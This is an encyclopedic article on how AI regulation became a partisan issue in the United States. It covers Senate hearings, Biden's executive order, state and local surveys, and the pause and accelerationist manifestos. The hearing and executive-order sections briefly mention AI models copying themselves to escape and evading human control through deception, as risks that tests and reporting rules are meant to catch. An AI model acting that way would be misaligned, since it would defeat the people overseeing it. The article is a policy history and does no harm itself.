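# Partisan polarisation over AI regulation in the United States and the safety-versus-innovation framing

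## The American debate over AI rules before the parties took sides

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) became a partisan issue in the United States between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Republicans and Democrats in Congress jointly proposed AI rules. By 2026 most Republicans in Congress favoured light regulation and most Democrats wanted stronger rules, although voters of both parties still largely supported regulation. Over the same years many politicians, investors and writers began describing AI policy as a contest between people who want safety and people who want innovation. Observers disagree about whether that description helped divide the parties, came after the division or never fitted it well.

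### Terms

Framing is the choice of which considerations to present to an audience. For example, one senator might describe a testing rule for AI as a burden on American industry, while another describes the same rule as consumer protection. The safety-versus-innovation framing presents AI policy as a trade-off between protection and progress, in which more of one means less of the other. The civilisational-fork framing presents it as a single choice between a path that will save civilisation and one that will ruin it.

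Elite polarisation occurs when the parties' politicians, donors and activists move further apart on an issue. In AI policy, this would happen if Republican members of Congress moved towards blocking state AI laws while Democratic members moved towards defending them. Mass polarisation occurs when the parties' voters move further apart, for example if a survey question on licensing AI companies once drew equal support from both parties' voters and later drew twice as much from one party's voters as from the other's. Elite polarisation can occur without mass polarisation.

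Sorting means that people's views come to line up with their party or camp, even if the overall spread of views does not change. Suppose half the country wants an AI licensing agency and half does not. If the supporters gradually gather in the Democratic Party and the opponents in the Republican Party, the country is still evenly split, but party now predicts a person's view. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leader showing supporters which side of an issue their party takes. Few voters have a view on computing thresholds for AI models, but a Republican who hears a Republican president denounce such thresholds learns his party's position.

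### Who makes the rules

Congress can pass a law that binds every AI company in the country. It can also override or block state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The president can issue executive orders telling federal agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, and the next president can cancel those orders. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can apply older laws to AI. Each state can pass laws for companies that do business there, and a rule in a large state such as California can change a product everywhere if the company prefers to build a single version.

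The states matter because Congress has seldom acted on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half as provisions in spending or defence bills, and none gave the government broad authority over AI. Meanwhile, states passed their own laws, and companies complained that the rules differed from state to state.

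### ChatGPT reaches Congress

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, federal AI law had dealt mostly with research and the government's own use of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview for Congress, Harris (2023) found that members of the 2021–22 Congress had introduced at least 75 bills with AI provisions and passed six. Members of the next Congress had introduced at least 40 by June 2023 and passed none.

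Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, argued that the chatbot's launch had begun a new political phase, which divided people who trusted government to write good AI rules from people who expected such rules to protect big companies from competition. Both groups included Republicans and Democrats. Perault had a stake in describing the debate this way, because he heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and by his own classification belongs to the second group. But City Journal, a conservative magazine unsympathetic to a pause in AI development, had also observed in spring 2023 that the debate was not following party lines.

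Some of the cross-party work on AI grew out of older partnerships. Mehlman and Perault point to a populist distrust of large technology companies that had already brought Democratic and Republican senators together on antitrust and children's online safety. Several of the same senators then turned to AI, regretting that they had done so little about social media.

### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program had read in his voice.

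Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators to regulate companies like his. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he proposed three measures when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specifics. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Outside experts would audit the results. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what the threshold for licensing should be. Altman answered that the computing power used to build a model would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. He wanted smaller companies and open-source developers to fall below the threshold.

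The sharpest exchange about an agency came when a Republican pressed a company for more regulation than it wanted. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI with nuclear power, which nobody may build without a licence. Altman agreed at once, and so did Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not. IBM favoured "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular risky uses of AI and none for the technology itself, and she thought existing regulators could start on that. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever. (Montgomery later conceded to Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for one.)

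Hawley disliked the agency idea for a different reason. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He proposed instead a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the companies, which the industry would not have found any more lenient.

Blumenthal had said in his opening remarks that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation", and no senator contradicted him. The worries that later fed the safety-versus-innovation framing also came up. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume both that Congress might rush in without understanding AI and hurt the technology, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said it could cause a slowdown that let China move faster, or impose burdens that only a company as big as his could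 carry. Marcus added that the big companies might capture the regulator. The witnesses offered these warnings as advice on how to design a regulator, not as reasons to go without one.

The harmony at the hearing is limited evidence of agreement between the parties. Nine Democrats and four Republicans attended, nobody had to vote, and two Republican members of the subcommittee, John Cornyn and Mike Lee, are not on the attendance list. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who had backed the idea of a federal AI agency, and Graham was the only Republican among them. *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, described a general consensus for regulating AI and disagreement over how and how much, and the transcript supports little more than that.

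### Three concerns under one word

Speakers agreed partly because they used the word "safety" for at least three concerns, each of which calls for different rules.

Catastrophic risk is the danger that AI causes harm on a vast scale, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk had a small part in the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs, and said that his worst fear was significant harm to the world only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named it. Hawley asked about a six-month pause in training the most powerful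 models, which an open letter had urged that spring, but near the end Marcus observed that the hearing had hardly touched long-term risk.

Bias and discrimination occur when AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others, for example when screening tenants or job applicants. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked whether the companies' models would serve people who speak languages other than English and worried that a workforce without much racial or gender diversity would build unfair tools.

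Harmful content is damaging material that a model writes, shows or repeats. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a real polling place, and it had sent voters to a made-up address. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content as examples of what the company's models refuse to produce.

A person can take one of these concerns seriously and find another trivial or objectionable. City Journal's essay described how the same heading covered both disputes over whether a chatbot should print a racial slur from *Huckleberry Finn* and disputes over machines that might end humanity. A conservative who wants the government to test models for weapons knowledge may see rules on bias or misinformation as censorship, and a civil rights lawyer may see talk of extinction as a distraction from people whom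 software already treats unfairly. As long as no bill forced them to choose among the concerns, such people could all say they supported AI safety.

### Two proposals from the Senate

On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a name that combined safety and innovation. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (democratic values, and elections above all) and explainability, meaning that users should be able to learn why a system gave a particular answer. In his speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called innovation the "north star" and argued that a lack of guardrails could stifle or even halt it. He was treating safeguards as a condition of progress rather than a trade-off against it. Schumer said that AI had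 to stay outside ordinary partisan fights, and he formed a leading group of two Democrats, himself and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds.

6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* noted that the plan was not legislative text and that nobody knew when Congress would start writing any. Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow, so he planned a series of "AI Insight Forums" at which executives, scientists, union leaders and civil rights advocates would argue in one room, on subjects from copyright to "guarding against doomsday scenarios". He kept the forums closed to the press and the public. Hawley had already told Axios (*Scoop*, 2023) that Schumer's interest was encouraging but that his record on social media legislation justified scepticism.

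Blumenthal and Hawley were more specific. Their subcommittee held another hearing in July, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summed up with the phrase "bipartisan unanimity" in *The Future is Here* (2023). The two senators announced a framework for an AI law on 8 September, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

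The text, from Senator Blumenthal's office, combined the licensing that Altman and Graham had wanted with the lawsuits that Hawley had wanted. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report serious incidents, and the body could audit them. Victims could sue, and companies could not invoke Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted export controls against China and Russia, disclosure of training data, a right to human review of decisions made with AI, and strict limits on generative AI for children. The word "innovation" is in none of the five headings. The plan was tougher than Schumer's,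 and it had the support of Hawley, a conservative Republican.

The subcommittee examined the plan on 12 September, with Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist among the witnesses (Crowell & Moring, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). Schumer held his first forum the next day (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

### Executive Order 14110

The White House moved faster than the Senate. In July 2023 it secured voluntary promises from AI companies to manage risks, and on 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the second is responsible innovation and competition. The others concern workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.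 The order addresses all three meanings of "safety". Its reporting rules cover weapons and loss of control, its civil rights principle covers bias, and its plan for labelling AI-generated material covers deceptive content.

The main binding duty that Biden's order placed on AI developers was to report to the government. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and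 evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming (structured testing by people who try to make a system fail).

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report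 foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity.

Much else in the order was voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidelines for developing and testing AI, but private developers had no general duty to follow them. The reporting rules required a company to disclose how its model did in red-teaming, but not to pass a test, obtain a licence or hold back a model that did badly. Biden went further on critical infrastructure, directing officials to work towards making suitable safety guidelines compulsory. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, so he could only encourage them to act.

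The two main parts of the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, a licensing body and a new right to sue, required legislation that Congress did not pass. The most detailed federal policy on AI was therefore an executive order by President Biden, which his successor, Donald Trump, revoked in January 2025, as a later order confirms (Federal Register, 2025).

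## How a new issue becomes partisan: theory and studies of state and local officials

State legislators had to deal with AI rules before the Senate did, and introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Some of the bills that passed had bipartisan support, while others immediately divided the parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this period in *How New Issues Become Polarized* to find out what makes legislators treat a new issue as partisan.

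Jacobson and colleagues start from the fact that neither party had a known position on AI in 2019. A legislator who receives a gun control bill already knows what her party thinks, but an AI bill could be about policing, hiring, insurance or privacy. They argue that the parties began to disagree when something in a bill reminded legislators of an argument they were already having. They call these reminders partisan triggers and name four: how supporters define the problem, the policy tool they choose, the people who campaign for and against the bill, and the established policy area it seems to belong to.

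The researchers looked for these triggers in a survey and in legislative records. In December 2021 they emailed the survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices answered, about 2%, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas answered. With only about 43 Democrats in the sample, a single Democrat could move the party's figure by more than two percentage points. The researchers also read the testimony, debates and votes behind five laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022. All five regulated some use of AI, which made them a harder test of cooperation than laws that only set up a task force.

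### The triggers in three states

Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial shows how much can depend on how a problem is defined. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. One legislator replied that the systems did not consider race, and a representative of Idaho's criminal defence lawyers called the bias "a theoretical potential problem", less serious than the real unfairness of the existing bail system. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that the public needed at least to be able to inspect it. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement to open its records to the public, and passed the bill unanimously. The new argument may not fully explain the vote,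 because the bill had also been weakened.

In Illinois the disagreement came more from the policy tool. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. The amendment carried no penalties, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

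The survey answers show the same pattern. Among Democrats, 67% wanted governments to regulate AI formally, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% would have left companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products.

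Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on mild tools can be a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat may vote for a notification law as a first step towards a stronger law, while a Republican votes for it to prevent the stronger one. Some of the goodwill in the Senate in 2023 could have been pseudo-consensus, although Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan was far from mild.

The best evidence on the third trigger, the people who take part, comes from Colorado. In 2021 its legislators debated a bill to stop insurers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year the state considered a bill to limit facial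 recognition, including a pause on new purchases by police and public schools. Six academics testified, all in favour. The only two opposing witnesses came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Although this bill was stricter than the insurance bill, it won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the earlier bill.

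Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to on AI. But businesses do not always want less regulation. In Idaho, the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the bill on risk-assessment software. Those insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software makes easier. The coalition's lobbying gave Republicans a business reason to regulate AI.

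The fourth trigger is placement in a policy subsystem, such as criminal justice or education. A subsystem is the group of officials, lobbyists and experts who regularly handle a subject, along with their usual ways of thinking about it. A bill that enters a subsystem tends to take on its existing disputes. For example, 51% of Democratic legislators and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits. The figures were 65% and 29% for autonomous weapons, but 28% and 31% for self-driving cars, which had no such history of dispute.

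Because AI fits into many subsystems, advocates can look for one where they are likely to find support, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which advocates pick the institution most likely to help them, such as a court instead of a legislature. In subsystem shopping, the institution can stay the same while the subject changes. Idaho's supporters presented their bill as a matter of government use of technology rather than criminal justice, helped by a civil liberties witness who described a lawsuit over an algorithm in the state's Medicaid programme. In Colorado, the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to see as another fight about policing.

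The case studies are more useful for identifying possible triggers of partisan division than for measuring their effects. The two Colorado bills differed in their subject, their witnesses, the strength of industry opposition and the prominence of race in the debate. Any of these differences could explain the Republican votes. The researchers also infer the advocates' strategies from bills and testimony, which do not show whether a sponsor chose a theme to avoid a party fight or because they believed in it.

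### Ethics, innovation and party in 2022

One survey question came close to the safety-versus-innovation framing. It asked legislators to choose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks will not be too difficult to address. The second was that those risks are a major concern and efforts to innovate need to take them more seriously. Among Democrats, 76% chose the second statement, as did 70% of Republicans. Of all the legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating at once rather than wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. Republicans were somewhat more likely to say that regulation would stifle innovation, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

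Jacobson and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind the answers to many questions. They used 12 questions and the 91 legislators who answered all of them. The strongest dimension, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern for ethics, regulation and careful management. Party had little to do with where a legislator stood on this dimension, but it mattered more on the second, which accounted for 21%.

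So in early 2022 state legislators disagreed roughly along the line that the safety-versus-innovation framing describes, but they had not divided along it by party, which left room for them to do so later. However, the researchers wrote several of the questions as a choice between innovation and ethics or regulation, which made the analysis likely to find such a dimension. The phrase "social and ethical risks" also suggests bias and privacy more readily than catastrophe, so the answers are weak evidence of legislators' views on existential risk.

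All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. The case studies include only bills that became law, so they leave out any that died because one party blocked them, which probably makes early AI politics look more cooperative than it was. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the opportunity for cooperation has since narrowed, as AI companies have lobbied more skilfully and proposals have become more demanding. Their own data stop in 2022, so they base that judgement on later events and other people's research.

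### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023, around the time Altman appeared in the Senate. They asked both groups whether the government should regulate AI.

| | Agreed in 2022 | Agreed in 2023 |
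|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

Public attention to AI grew enormously in those twelve months. Republican officials became much more willing to regulate it, moving from minority to majority support, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that the parties drifted steadily apart as AI became more prominent.

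The narrowing is less certain than the overall rise. Hatz and colleagues tested whether Republicans had moved more than Democrats, but the result was not statistically significant, so the two parties may have moved by similar amounts. The researchers also surveyed different people each year, so they could not observe individuals changing their minds. Neither limitation is evidence that the parties diverged. However, most of these officials govern small places, and their views may not match those of the state and federal politicians who write most AI law.

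Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers on most of AI's risks and benefits, including surveillance, misinformation and jobs. They differed more on policy, especially on policies their parties had fought about long before AI. Hatz and colleagues scored support on a five-point scale and adjusted for factors such as age, education and the kind of place an official served. They estimated that Republicans' support was about 1.7 points lower than Democrats' for universal basic income and 1.3 points lower for higher corporate taxes. The difference was only about 0.6 points for rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. They found no significant party difference on stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of officials supported.

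More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. That makes their support for regulation less secure than the percentages suggest, because people who know little about an issue are most likely to take their view from a party leader.

### The climate comparison

People who worried about AI feared a partisan split well before there was one, usually with climate change in mind. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed politicisation among the ways society could lose its ability to discuss existential risk from AI. They cited research by McCright and Dunlap and by Hart and Nisbet showing that Americans' beliefs about climate change correlate strongly with their party. They warned that discussion of AI would get worse if arguments about it became tied to party in the same way.

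Critch and Krueger were concerned about more than lost votes in Congress. They also cited an argument that climate scientists may understate their own risk estimates for fear of seeming alarmist. Researchers in a politicised field can start to censor themselves, and then even open-minded officials get worse advice.

A correlation between party and belief does not explain how the parties came to divide. Both parties once had prominent supporters of climate action. John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee in 2008, had sponsored bills to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Political scientists often explain such later divisions by party cues. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to immigration, summarises the theory, which dates back to Zaller's work in 1992. People follow cues most readily when an issue is complex, when they know little about it, or when the cue fits what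 they already believe. They may even reject the view of experts if politicians they favour challenge it. Other researchers found that cues contributed heavily to distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic.

AI fits the theory well because it is complex and few voters follow it closely, but it fits the climate comparison less well. Climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the planet. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophe, so a Republican who doubts that AI will kill everyone is not rejecting a scientific consensus. In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger quote, machine-learning researchers estimated the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimates were a 20% chance of an "extremely good" outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

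Business has also been less united over AI regulation than the comparison with climate policy implies. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, and Idaho's bail insurers wanted rules for software that threatened their business. Finally, AI regulation covers more separate issues. The parties could fight bitterly over bias in hiring software and still agree to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, whereas most climate policy concerns the same emissions.

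Some people concerned about AI risk doubted that a party split would be so harmful. *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?* (2019) is an online discussion among followers of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Participants debated whether donors worried about existential risk should back Andrew Yang, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. One feared that AI safety would end up in a "standard policy tug-o-war" between Republicans and Democrats. Another replied that much major legislation has come from partisan effort. A party that adopts a cause brings it voters, staff and organisation, and can pass laws when it wins a majority. This participant added that bipartisan ideas are more agreeable but easier for politicians to ignore.

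Democrats passed Colorado's insurance law without Republican votes, which shows that one party's backing can be enough. The other party can later undo a policy, however, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but to pass one in Congress, a party needs control of both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Partisan backing therefore looks more useful in a state that one party dominates than in Congress.

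In the same discussion, one participant observed that job automation, Yang's most prominent theme, had not become a partisan issue, meaning that Democrats and Republicans had not taken opposite party lines. Another thought it had already become polarised, meaning that people had hardened opinions and could no longer discuss it rationally. The distinction matters for judging the two supposed camps on AI, because researchers and investors can be polarised in this second sense for years without the parties dividing.

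### Is the American pattern unusual?

If American parties divided over AI because of something specific to the United States, such as its campaign finance or one president's opinions, parties elsewhere should not show the same divide. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides a partial test. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026, and picked out the 5,317 about AI and work. They used a language model to classify what each speaker thought AI meant for work and what the speaker wanted done about it, and checked a sample against human judgements.

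Parties disagreed mainly over whether to enable AI, through investment and support for firms, or restrict it, through safeguards, limits and workers' rights. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties overwhelmingly described AI as an opportunity and wanted to enable it. Radical left parties described it as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, and mostly wanted regulation. Green parties split evenly between enabling and restricting AI. Social democrats described it as a threat about as often as an opportunity, but leaned towards enabling it.

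The direction of the American division therefore looks ordinary, since in many countries the right is keener on AI and the left more inclined to restrain it. The main American party of the left may, however, have moved unusually far towards regulation, given that social democrats elsewhere still lean the other way. The comparison is loose, because Democrats would be spread across several parties in Europe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who in 2026 proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, sound much like the radical left abroad, but other Democrats do not.

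Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour enabling it, even after accounting for ideology and country. Since January 2025 Republicans have held the presidency and Democrats have been in opposition, so ideology and office have pushed each party in the same direction, which makes the two influences hard to separate. The study covers only what politicians said about AI and jobs, not their votes or their views on catastrophic risk.

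*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards and found, in preliminary results, that academics rather than politicians were steering the debate. Newspaper articles are not a record of party positions, but the Swedish case suggests that a country can have a lively debate about AI risk before its parties take it up.

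### Four explanations and how to test them

The research suggests four testable explanations for the American split. The simplest is that ideology led Republicans, who trust markets more and regulators less than Democrats do, to oppose AI rules once the rules became concrete. The second is that organised interests, such as companies, investors and advocacy groups, won over politicians with money, lobbying and expertise. The third is that party leaders took positions for their own reasons and their followers adopted them. The fourth is that rhetoric was the main cause, because the safety-versus-innovation and civilisational-fork framings led people to see two sides where there had been many views.

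| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology about government | The parties differ over agencies and binding rules even where they agree about risks. The difference appears before leaders take a stand and outlasts them. | Politicians who favour small government support strict AI rules, or the parties' positions swing quickly while their general views stay the same. |
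| Organised interests | Money and lobbying arrive before positions change. Members of one party differ according to the industries and donors they depend on. | Politicians take their positions before the money arrives, or keep them when it goes to their opponents. |
| Leaders' cues | Followers shift soon after a leader speaks, and shift back if the leader does. The same policy gains or loses support with the name attached to it. | Voters and lower officials divide before their leaders do, or ignore them. |
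| Rhetoric | The framings spread before votes divide. Hearing them pushes Democrats and Republicans apart even without a party label. | The framings become common only after votes divide, or members of both parties react to them in the same way. |

The studies of officials give some support to ideology as an explanation. State legislators differed by party over formal regulation in early 2022, when hardly any national leader had taken a stand on it, and the parliamentary speeches show a similar left-right pattern abroad. But ideology does not explain why support for regulation among Republican local officials rose by 25 points in a year, since their general view of government can hardly have changed that fast. Ideology may explain which side each party would take if they divided, but not when they would divide.

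The clearest sign of organised interests' influence comes from Idaho, where bail insurers gave Republicans a reason to vote for regulation. The local officials' shift is at least compatible with cues from party leaders. In spring 2023 prominent Republicans such as Graham and Hawley were calling for AI rules, so Republican officials had little reason to think their party opposed them. The evidence for rhetoric is weakest, because Democratic and Republican state legislators chose alike when the survey offered them a choice between innovation and ethics. If the safety-versus-innovation framing later divided them, it probably needed help from a leader or a lobby that told each party which side to take.

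Dates alone will not always separate these explanations. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found in daily polling that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the November 2024 election. It lists three possible reasons, all of which fit that timing: Republicans may have liked the technology's growing commercial use, Democrats may have disliked Elon Musk's association with it, or people may see more to gain from new technology when their own party is about to take power. Politicians who broke with their party are more informative, because a Republican who supported AI rules after the party's leaders had turned against them must have had a reason that outweighed their cue.

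## Manifestos, posts and press coverage that named two camps

Most of the language describing two AI camps dates from 2023, before the parties in Congress divided over AI regulation. It came from a few open letters, essays and pseudonymous accounts on X (formerly Twitter). The writers were mostly researchers, programmers and investors. They addressed AI companies, engineers and the public, and rarely mentioned Democrats or Republicans.

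### The case for slowing down

When Hawley asked about a pause at the May 2023 hearing, he was referring to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter released that March. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. They asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

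The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace people, and they did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide such matters. They said developers should build a powerful system only when they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, with stronger grounds for confidence when the potential effects are greater. OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

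The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. They also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm. Blumenthal and Hawley's plan that September included several of the same measures.

The letter closes with a mild form of the civilisational-fork framing, in which society can either enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already has or rush unprepared into a fall. Both paths include AI, and the choice is about preparation. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. But the signatories also wanted laboratories to use the pause to write rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That seems a lot to achieve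 in six months, so readers who suspected the pause would last much longer had some reason to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in the Time magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). He reasoned that researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and that learning to make superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expected the first failure with a superhuman system to kill everyone.

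Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He argued that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

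This is the civilisational-fork framing in its strongest form, since Yudkowsky saw no alternative to extinction except shutting AI development down. His proposal makes sense to someone nearly certain of disaster, but it looks more dangerous than the problem to someone who puts the chance at a few per cent. Some readers who shared his general worry raised that objection, and others feared he would put the public off.

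The extinction statement was far shorter and asked for far less. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published one sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, along with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The sentence did not present a choice between two paths or propose a policy. One signatory could want a ban and another only more research, and the heads of three competing laboratories could sign without slowing their work. Their signatures helped make extinction a respectable subject, but also led critics to ask what the companies hoped to gain.

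### The case for speeding up

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts, the best known being Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Its founders chose the name as a response to effective altruism. They argued that civilisation advances by capturing more energy and producing more intelligence, and that markets guide this growth better than any planner. They also feared that whoever gained the power to restrain AI would use that power to control everyone else. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then founded an AI hardware company.

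Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, addressed five fears about AI a week after the extinction statement. He thought four of them mistaken:

- AI will not decide to kill people, because it is mathematics and code. It has no evolved drives and will no more come alive than a toaster will.
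- Harmful output will not ruin society. The greater danger is that activists and governments will use the fear of it to censor AI.
- AI will not cause mass unemployment. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs.
- AI will not cause crippling inequality, because its owners earn most by selling it to as many people as possible.

Andreessen accepted the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposed using AI for defence and enforcing existing laws, since he knew of no proposed misuse that was not already illegal. The essay, on the website of his firm, a16z, ends by arguing that the greatest risk is that China will win global dominance in AI and spread an authoritarian version of it. Andreessen therefore wanted the United States to develop AI as fast as possible.

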